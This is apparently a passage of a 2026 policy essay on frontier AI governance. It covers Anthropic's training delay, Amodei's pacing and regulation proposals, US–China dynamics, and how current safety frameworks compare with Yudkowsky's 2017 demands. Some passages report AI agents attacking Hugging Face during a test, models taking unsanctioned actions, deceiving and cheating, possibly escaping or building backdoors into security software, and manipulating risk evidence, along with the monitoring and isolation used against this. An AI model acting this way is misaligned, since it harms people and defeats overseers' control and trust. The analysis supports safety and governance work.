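Anthropic's finding brings the earlier example close to reality. The company apparently expects to have a highly capable model soon, but OpenAI is close behind or level with it, so clear evidence of a lasting lead is hard to imagine. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration, so strong evidence that every competitor can show the risk is contained is just as unlikely. Neither delay commitment therefore seems to apply. The old policy would have required ASL-4 security, which Karnofsky had thought unachievable without a pause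 or severe restrictions.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The postponement let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement.

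Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He recommends that the law require every developer to wait at least 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, found Anthropic's 14 days absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed for the sake of argument that a self-improving series of models would need six more generations to become overwhelmingly dangerous. Anthropic's waits would then add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the rule Amodei recommends.

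Karnofsky predicted that no company would pause significantly because of a responsible scaling policy, and these events do not refute him. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures rather than the crossing of a preset threshold. Anthropic's delay came in the same month as its finding about the threshold, but Amodei linked the delay to his proposals for pacing and legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the voluntary steps as experiments, with no permanent commitment. Six weeks is also short compared with the years Karnofsky thought an ASL-4 pause might take.

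The prediction never got a fair test at Anthropic, however, because the company removed the requirement in February and reported reaching the corresponding threshold in November. If it had kept the rule, it would have had to choose between stopping and openly breaking or rewriting its policy. Karnofsky would probably have expected a rewrite, but he helped bring about the February change, so that change isn't independent evidence that he was right.

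The delay does weaken a broader argument against unilateral action. Anthropic delayed by at least six weeks without a promise from its rivals to do the same, and nobody has shown that they became more reckless as a result. Reuters reported that Anthropic's share price was up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a longer pause would hurt the company far more. But if Anthropic can accept a six-week delay, it could have promised at least that much in advance.

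### Conditional standards under the five tests

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are meant to keep catastrophic risks reliably low while AI advances rapidly. For its own conduct, Anthropic aims to make the benefits of its models outweigh their harms to the world. That goal is reasonable, but it allows a high risk if the expected benefits are large enough or the alternative is worse. The threshold for "catastrophic" has also risen, from thousands of deaths in version 1.0 to, generally, existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems in version 3.

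Anthropic derives its recommended safeguards from particular threats, so a critic can dispute the reasoning at each threshold. It bases its own plan on what it thinks it can achieve. Neither seems to be carried over from the 2017 plan, since Anthropic gives a new reason for each. The reason for its own plan explains why it promises less than it recommends, but does not show that the lower level is safe enough.

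If every developer adopted version 3, the industry could settle into either of two stable states. In one, all developers have strong safeguards, and the second commitment obliges each to keep up with the rest. In the other, all have weak safeguards and none is clearly ahead, so no delay commitment applies and each can cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. Nothing in the appendix moves the industry from the second state to the first, and Anthropic relies on example, advocacy and eventually regulation to do that.

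Anthropic's standard is much more explicit than earlier versions about what the company will do when other developers don't comply. Anthropic will carry on with its own plan, publish its assessment of the risk and campaign for rules. It thinks third parties should decide which developers have to justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. Amodei has since said that voluntary rules cannot suffice, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. The standard therefore covers Anthropic's own conduct when a rival is careless, but leaves stopping that rival to governments.

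Some failures would be visible. Anthropic could miss the goals in its roadmap, an outside reviewer could reject its Risk Report, and a third party checks about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. None of these findings would oblige it to stop. Anthropic has also acknowledged to investors that it did not always notice significant acceleration immediately and might miss it again. On November 5 its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public could learn from such a report that a model has become dangerous sooner than it would from an accident. Under version 3, Anthropic could publish that finding, obtain the approvals it needs and continue.

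## Restraining the least careful developer without a pivotal act

None of these strategies restrains a developer that ignores it. The main argument against multipolar strategies starts from this gap:

1. Careful developers can at best make their own systems safe.
2. Within months or a few years, a less careful developer will be able to build an equally powerful system.
3. One such system could cause an existential catastrophe, even if the careful developers' systems are already running.
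4. Nothing in the careful developers' standards stops the other developer.
5. A multipolar strategy is therefore incomplete until it includes some other way to end the acute risk period.

Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2021 group chat. He thought a handful of coordinated projects could not stop "somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone 3 months or 2 years later". He thought a handful of major governments could not either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He saw little point in merely slowing the next competitor if "we all die at the end".

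Current estimates of the gap between developers fall within his range. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei, reports that Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month this year. One of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of model performance in November.

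A single index doesn't show that two models are equally good at dangerous tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly have much stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is probably wider than the index suggests. But even a year's gap is short, and open weights make the problem harder. Anyone can download a model with open weights and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so the least careful developer may be someone who could never have trained the model.

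The argument shows that something must do what a pivotal act would do, but not that it must be a pivotal act. One reply denies the third step, because careful systems that come earlier and are more numerous might protect the world from a careless one. The other replies accept that step and propose restraining the careless developer through national law, joint pacing or an agreement with China.

### Defence by careful systems

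Amodei wrote in his November essay that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Christiano made a similar point about using up the "free energy" that an unaligned system would need. Both assume that defenders will have a long enough head start and that defence is not much harder than attack.

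The assumption is most plausible for cyberattacks. Anthropic found and fixed thousands of security problems in its own systems while it postponed its next model, and other organisations could do the same with a good enough model. But hospitals, banks and power companies would all have to finish their repairs before an equally capable model became freely available, which Amodei estimates could happen within six to 12 months.

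Biological weapons are a harder case. In a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei conceded that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders with these weapons and that a catastrophe could be much more severe. If defence fails in even one field that could produce an existential catastrophe, the third step of the argument still holds.

The defending systems also have to be reliable, because a network of unreliable systems guarding the world's computers could itself become a danger. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

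Caution can also shorten defenders' head start. Anthropic offers its most powerful released model, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. This keeps it from attackers, but also from most of the people who would have to defend themselves. If the leading companies slow down and open-weight developers do not, defenders have even less time to prepare.

### National law with power to block a model

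Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei wrote in the June essay that this had been right while the risks were unclear, because rigid rules could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He had seen this in Anthropic's scaling policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up most of the effort. He now thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, and his model was the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

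Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above some threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A public agency or government-authorised private organisations could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release if the model posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying legislative framework, adds that developers should publish regular risk reports.

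This directly answers the fourth step, because a law can bind a developer that rejects everyone else's standards. The government's June order against Anthropic is a precedent of sorts. It kept the company's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

The June proposal had a serious gap, however, because it gave the government power only over deployment. A model can do harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. Amodei's November proposal closes much of this gap by also letting the authorities stop training and internal use.

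Writing a law that covers every developer whose models could be dangerous is harder. Methods improve, so a later model may be dangerous even if it uses less computing power than the law's threshold. The November proposal applies to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier. It might not cover a company a year behind, even if that company's models can do everything that made last year's best models dangerous. A law that sets fixed capability thresholds for all developers would avoid this problem.

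Critics also doubt the people who would enforce such a law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who can switch it off (quoted in Freedom Bunker). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers. Thresholds can exempt most small companies, but the law fails at its purpose unless newcomers that reach a dangerous capability face the same rules as everyone else.

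Some opponents of new rules think that product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a faulty product causes, would make companies careful enough. Amodei wants to keep liability but says it is not enough, and Mowshowitz agrees because companies' incentives are not aligned with safety. Liability is particularly weak against existential catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and nobody would be left to sue.

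The immediate obstacle to binding regulation in the United States is President Trump, who opposes it. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November elections, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. They would need 11 to override a veto, along with up to 40 more votes in the House. Wiblin thinks they could probably overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the bill until it does little good.

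He is more hopeful about narrower measures such as export controls, incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protection, and about attaching rules to must-pass legislation. In polls he cites, four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would address the danger more directly than testing does, but it faces the same veto and would also apply only in the United States.

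### The call for joint pacing

In late July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI development. According to Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which opposes the letter, more than 1,200 people have signed it, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

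Amodei turned the idea into a plan on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

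The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
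3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators come first because no company can trust a promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately. He warned that parts of the second step would need government support and are "legally challenging", presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. He considered regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

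In the essay, Amodei also answers Yudkowsky's question about what a delay is for. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This is a reasonable answer for the companies that do the work, but it helps against a careless developer only if that developer uses the results.

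By the evening of September 12, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly supported the proposal. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel.

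Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On September 29, however, he signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it as a call for steps similar to his own first step. Two of the companies that signed had leaders who had criticised the slowdown. They probably signed because the accord is legally unenforceable and these provisions do not limit anyone's pace.

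### From a plan to legislation

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes five principles for a law and describes what Anthropic has already done. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of both in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic says it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before general release and when a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; publication of serious incidents | Its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off an assessment before more powerful training runs |
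| Testing and audits | Tests by an agency or a licensed third party; power to stop release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | Held back general releases until it is better at detecting misuse |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Begun to work with such evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors; an agency can extend it | A trial wait of 14 days, with safety and security work exempt |
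| Pacing | Power to stop training or deployment if a model reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Postponed the next model's initial training until January; moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow |

Anthropic now also requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Small internal research projects continue during the postponement.

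The fourth principle targets full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it changes the next one. Amodei compares it to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says companies that obey them should still be liable for harm they cause through negligence.

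Anthropic accepted some of these concrete steps before any rival did. But it had already told investors in late October about a training delay of more than a month to protect its model weights. A sceptic can therefore read the November announcement as a new explanation for an old decision, though the two explanations are compatible, since Amodei also gives security as a reason.

The evaluators are a more important test, because the other promises depend on them. Mowshowitz praised the commitment but reports that companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator paid that much has a strong reason not to offend its client. Karpf (2026) repeats his objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace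 the Frontier?* that no government penalty backs voluntary evaluators, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

The industry also did not visibly slow down after September. Ten days after the first essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled a new model minutes later. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". That is consistent with the essay, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the industry is pacing itself or moving at its usual speed. A legal speed limit would have to define the frontier, but in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure it.

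### How much time a wait would gain

A waiting period is easier to check than a general promise to slow down. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published three weeks before Amodei's second essay, describes one way to set it up. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of the model's weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, employees may use that version only for safety testing. The legislature could start with 10 days and increase the wait towards 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would let improved methods accumulate and make the next jump in capability larger.

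A short wait gains little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Häggström's simpler calculation, which assumed six more generations of models, gave a delay of 360 days for the 60-day rule. The results differ largely because he assumed that each wait stops all progress, whereas in the AI Futures model, research continues with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

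Both results depend on guesses about how AI will speed up research. But Gould and Bostock's reason for the smaller figure is convincing, and it suggests that waiting 60 to 90 days would not gain the year or two that Amodei wants. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days, and by about 2.1 days when it is 60. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about 174 days after each new model. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule, that only AI systems trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research.

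A stricter rule brings back the problem of the careless developer. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead of Chinese ones and slow down by *D* months while the Chinese continue at the same speed. Their remaining lead is

*L* − *D*.

With *L* between six and 12 months, a delay of 126 days (about four months) would use up between a third and 70% of the lead, and a delay of one or two years would use up all of it. Chinese developers might slow down too, if they learn partly from American models, and better chip controls could increase *L*. Without one of these effects, if Amodei's estimate of the lead is right, democracies alone can't slow down by as much as he thinks would make AI much safer.

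### Agreement with China

Amodei's plan for China combines pressure with negotiation. He wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In June he also proposed a coalition of democracies, similar to the entente he described in 2024, that would admit other countries if they met its standards.

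The pressure supports pacing because a longer lead leaves more room for delay, but it may make an agreement less likely. The Decoder described the June coalition as Cold War logic. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the September appeal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. A Chinese official who reads both essays could fairly conclude that Amodei wants China both to slow down and to stay behind. Wiblin replies that stronger export controls would improve the American position in any later negotiation. That could work if China expects the controls to end once it agrees, but Amodei's coalition would require much more of new members than safe AI, including that they reject AI-powered repression.

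Verification is the other common objection. Dossier argues that nobody could inspect AI progress inside an authoritarian state, so an agreement would in practice slow down only the United States. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what models can do, but an agreement could instead limit chips and large data centres, which inspectors can count. These limits would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less computing power, and China would still have to let the inspectors in.

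China's government probably could slow its own companies down. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania points out that the government readily uses force to suppress things it considers harmful, and asks why it has not already done so with AI research. If he is right, it has the means but lacks the motive. An incident as alarming as the one at Hugging Face might supply the motive. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which would let them discuss such an incident but do not commit them to slow down.

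Theft could make a lead irrelevant. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, slowing those companies down would not keep their strongest models from China. Security against states, which Anthropic has found hard to achieve, is therefore necessary for pacing as well as for protecting one company's models.

### Whether joint pacing is a pivotal process

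Joint pacing has the form of Critch's pivotal process, because many companies, evaluators, legislatures and governments would each do part of the work and no developer would gain power over the rest. It also rejects the pivotal act more clearly than any earlier strategy. A company that planned to stop everyone else would be unlikely to invite outsiders to watch its most secret work or ask for a law that could halt its own training.

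But a pivotal process also has to produce a pivotal outcome, and a delay is not one. Pacing could lead to such an outcome in two ways. Researchers might use the time to find alignment methods so cheap and effective that even careless developers adopt them. Or governments might extend the fifth principle to every country and keep it in force, so that nobody could train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Amodei's essays mainly support the first. He wrote in June that the most powerful systems may soon resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aeroplanes, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures, which he did not want to design yet. The current proposals are therefore at most the beginning of a pivotal process.

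Developers have partly given up the assumption that coordination is out of reach. In February, Anthropic weakened its promises because it expected other developers to carry on if it stopped. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking those developers to slow down together. This was a change of degree, since Anthropic had always wanted industry-wide rules. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, which makes the two objections hard to separate. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

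Events since September support some of Yudkowsky's expectations from 2021. He thought some leading developers would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and several have now said they would. He also warned that officials might treat public fear of AI as a reason to build it first, and Trump's reply to Amodei comes close to that. But American voters seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion from their fears. Yudkowsky did not expect public alarm to produce useful policy, and the next Congress will be a better test of that prediction than the first reactions of two presidents.

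### Joint pacing under the five tests

The aim of pacing is to let safety work keep up with capabilities. This is more specific than making AI companies compete on safety, but it concerns only how fast safety work advances relative to capabilities and does not define an acceptable level of risk. If safety work is far behind when pacing starts, it could advance as fast as capabilities from then on and still be far behind.

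Amodei explains why a delay would be useful, but he does not derive its length from the goal of gaining a year or two. Sixty to 90 days may be a sensible time for examining one model, but the available modelling suggests that it falls well short of that goal. The fifth principle justifies its delay better, since it would make a developer wait for as long as its safeguards are inadequate. The principle's strictness would depend on thresholds that nobody has written yet.

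If every developer in the world complied, pacing would reduce their combined risk in a way that one company's pause cannot, because no competitor would take the cautious developer's customers or its place at the frontier. Pacing would still need a limit on the combined risk, which approving each model separately does not provide.

Pacing handles non-compliance better than the other strategies because it asks governments to stop a careless developer and describes the powers they would need. This plan covers American companies if Congress passes the law and either the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. For developers in China and anyone who already has a copy of an open-weight model, Pacing relies on export controls, defence and an agreement that the American and Chinese governments have not begun to negotiate.

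Finally, Amodei has not said what would show that pacing had failed. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January, but it will judge that progress itself. The speed of capability gains would be a better sign. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. If evaluators find no lower figure after a year of pacing, then pacing has failed. Evaluators would need enough access to make the comparison and permission to publish it. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

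## The adequacy demands of 2017 compared with the frameworks of 2026

Leading developers have published documents that address much of what Yudkowsky's 2017 list covers. Anthropic's scaling policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI has the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as focused on specific regulatory obligations. OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of the *Preparedness Framework*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company began to rewrite that framework in August, and OpenAI described its newer procedures in November.

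None of these companies was answering Yudkowsky, so matching their rules to his six dimensions takes some interpretation.

| Dimension | "Adequate" in 2017 | What developers ask in 2026 | Reason they give | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in command understands alignment; the board accepts that technical leaders may erase the system | Safety officers, board committees and, at Anthropic, a trust; Anthropic recommends limits on insiders up to the chief executive | Accountability inside and outside the company | Replaced |
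| Closure | Everyone agrees with secrecy; people learn only what they need to know | Secrecy about methods and some evidence of risk, but publication of safety work | Theft, trade secrets, public safety | Kept at a lower level |
| Operational security | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without a nonroutine effort | Anthropic promises ASL-3 and recommends roughly RAND's SL4; OpenAI trains without live internet access; Google DeepMind has a "Security Level 2+" | Stolen models could help attackers; models could escape | Kept for a new reason, with a lower promised level |
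| Common good commitment | Leaders commit themselves to something like coherent extrapolated volition | Mission statements; Anthropic weighs benefits against costs | AI should benefit humanity | Dropped |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead with deep insight has almost unlimited influence; the project builds a minimal AGI | Written safety arguments, tests and monitoring | Flexibility, and confidence before each step | Replaced |
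| Resources | A two-year lead over everyone else | Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if its close rivals all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match | A lone pause could let careless developers set the pace | Replaced |

### Who commands the project

Yudkowsky wanted the right people in charge. The 2026 frameworks include no test of what leaders understand about alignment, and instead divide decisions among several offices. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company may do next. They must report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy.

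A Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI may review decisions about a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its framework in April. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

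These arrangements guard against an executive who might press ahead for commercial reasons or misuse the system personally, whereas the fear in 2017 was of a board member who might publish it. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go furthest. It thinks that once AI can automate research, companies will probably need controls that stop even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers from getting around the rules on internal use. Such controls would restrict the kind of technical lead Yudkowsky wanted, one with "effectively unlimited political capital".

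But Anthropic only recommends the controls. It plans instead to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, a method that can reveal an abuse without preventing it.

The role of government has changed even more. Yudkowsky's "excellent" grade required that no local authority could undo the project's safety measures, and he ruled out any project directly answerable to Trump or Putin. This fits a project that intends to act alone, since it has to keep governments from taking over its system. Amodei now wants public authorities to be able to stop his company's training runs, which fits a company that wants its rivals restrained and so needs a government strong enough to restrain it too.

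Anthropic also has new owners to satisfy. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public on November 19, the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days later, so going public has not ruled out modest sacrifices. The trust has not yet faced a public test in which safety would cost shareholders a great deal.

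### Secrecy and security

Anthropic's scaling policy sets security standards for model weights but not for research ideas, which Yudkowsky thought were almost as dangerous to leak. In practice, the company has begun to protect ideas too. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it plans to move more of its research into secure computing environments to guard its "algorithmic secrets". In July, Anthropic also changed its promise to show completely unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. It cited its growth and the need to compartmentalize some highly sensitive information.

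By Yudkowsky's grades this is closer to "improving" than to "adequate", since a closed group works inside a larger, more open organisation. Anthropic also has a reason to stay partly open, because in Amodei's account of the race to the top, other companies can adopt safety techniques only after someone publishes them. Publishing them is compatible with the 2017 demand as long as they reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Some may reveal a good deal, because people who learn how to monitor a model's reasoning also learn something about how it reasons.

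Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security close to what Yudkowsky asked for, but it promises less itself. Its reasons also differ from his, because it raises the required protection as the harm a thief could do increases. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework describes "Security Level 2+" as an improvement on the company's earlier standard. If the numbering follows RAND's, this level should stop professional hackers but not the most capable states.

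OpenAI uses one of the measures Yudkowsky demanded, but for a different reason. He wanted AGI code kept in a guarded server room with no outside connection, mainly to protect it from spies. OpenAI now restricts what a model may do on its computer, isolates the work in virtual machines and cuts the whole training cluster off from the internet, mainly to prevent the model from escaping. This isolation also makes theft harder, but it does not replace the employee screening Yudkowsky also demanded, because an insider can still carry information out.

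These two aims can conflict at Anthropic. Mathur reports that the company is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and that Claude is speeding up the work. This removes one route for thieves, but it also means that an AI system helps write the software that protects AI systems. If Claude had goals its makers did not know about, it could build in a way to escape. Anthropic's policy lists sabotage by AI systems inside AI companies as a threat, so human engineers or independent tools would have to check the new software carefully.

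### Values and understanding

The 2017 demand for a commitment to the common good is absent from the rules of the 2026 frameworks, though developers still invoke the common good in their statements. OpenAI opens its *Preparedness Framework* with its mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to outweigh their downsides. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that it applies its framework alongside Google's AI Principles. Yudkowsky anticipated such statements and wrote that publishing one was not enough. He wanted leaders to commit to a careful way of choosing humanity's long-run future, and none of these statements includes that commitment.

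The companies have little need for this commitment as long as none of them holds a veto over the others. But Anthropic's highest threshold covers AI that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, and a company that reached that threshold well ahead of its rivals would have something like the veto Yudkowsky worried about. In its recent proposal for shared limits, OpenAI wants common rules that leave no company with a monopoly. It also says it would rather give up superintelligence than risk humanity's control over its own future. This promise is stronger than a mission statement, but OpenAI would judge for itself when the risk had become too great.

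Yudkowsky looked for alignment mindset in people, and wanted a technical lead who could invent deep new safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI now look for it in documents, and want arguments that other people can examine. Anthropic says fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for future models, so it now specifies what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

Part of the 2017 demand survives in safety cases and monitoring. Yudkowsky wanted the project to write down the assumptions behind its alignment plan and keep checking whether they were true. A good safety case records the assumptions, and monitoring does some of the checking. Another part may survive in how companies choose their methods. Yudkowsky expected the need for alignment to limit which designs a project could use, because more capable designs are often harder to understand. According to Mathur,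 Anthropic now assesses whether people can still monitor its models before it adopts a significant new algorithm. If it rejected a much faster training method because it would make models too hard to monitor, that would be good evidence of the mindset Yudkowsky wanted.

Anthropic comes closest to his way of thinking in its recommendations for automated research. It warns that by the time research is automated, AI systems may do much of the work behind a risk assessment and may be good at deception, so it recommends that analysts consider whether the models have manipulated the key evidence.

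Neither the exceptional technical leader nor the minimal AGI appears in the 2026 frameworks. Companies that sell general-purpose systems want each model to do more than the last, not as little as possible. Replacing the leader with a written argument gives outsiders something they can inspect, whereas they could hardly check whether someone had the insight that Yudkowsky thought only he and a few others possessed. But as he wrote in 2017, people with ordinary caution may be unable to recognise deeper thinking, so a safety argument can satisfy every reviewer and still contain a fatal mistake.

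### From gaining a lead to using one

The 2017 demands required a project to obtain a two-year lead, whereas no 2026 framework requires a company to get ahead. Anthropic promises to delay as needed for safety when it has a clear lead, or when every close competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

Amodei still sees an advantage in leading. He writes that the race to the top works better for the company in front because it has more influence over the others, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He values a lead largely for that influence, whereas Yudkowsky valued it as time to work on alignment.

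Developers still need extra time for safety, and they have begun to measure part of it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for its most capable training runs. On the same hardware, a 100-day run would take about 120 days. Yudkowsky had estimated, using analogies with spacecraft, that careful development takes at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. OpenAI's figure comes from an actual precaution, but it covers only one safeguard at one stage, so it does not contradict his estimate.

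### Demands that were not on the 2017 list

The new frameworks also make demands that none of the six dimensions covers, such as reporting risks to the public. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed. In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A closed project in 2017 would have kept much of this information secret.

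Another new demand is outside review. Anthropic's reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They see everything the company can legally show them, and they can publish their disagreements if they leave out confidential details. Google DeepMind is much less specific, saying only that it involves outsiders "where required or appropriate".

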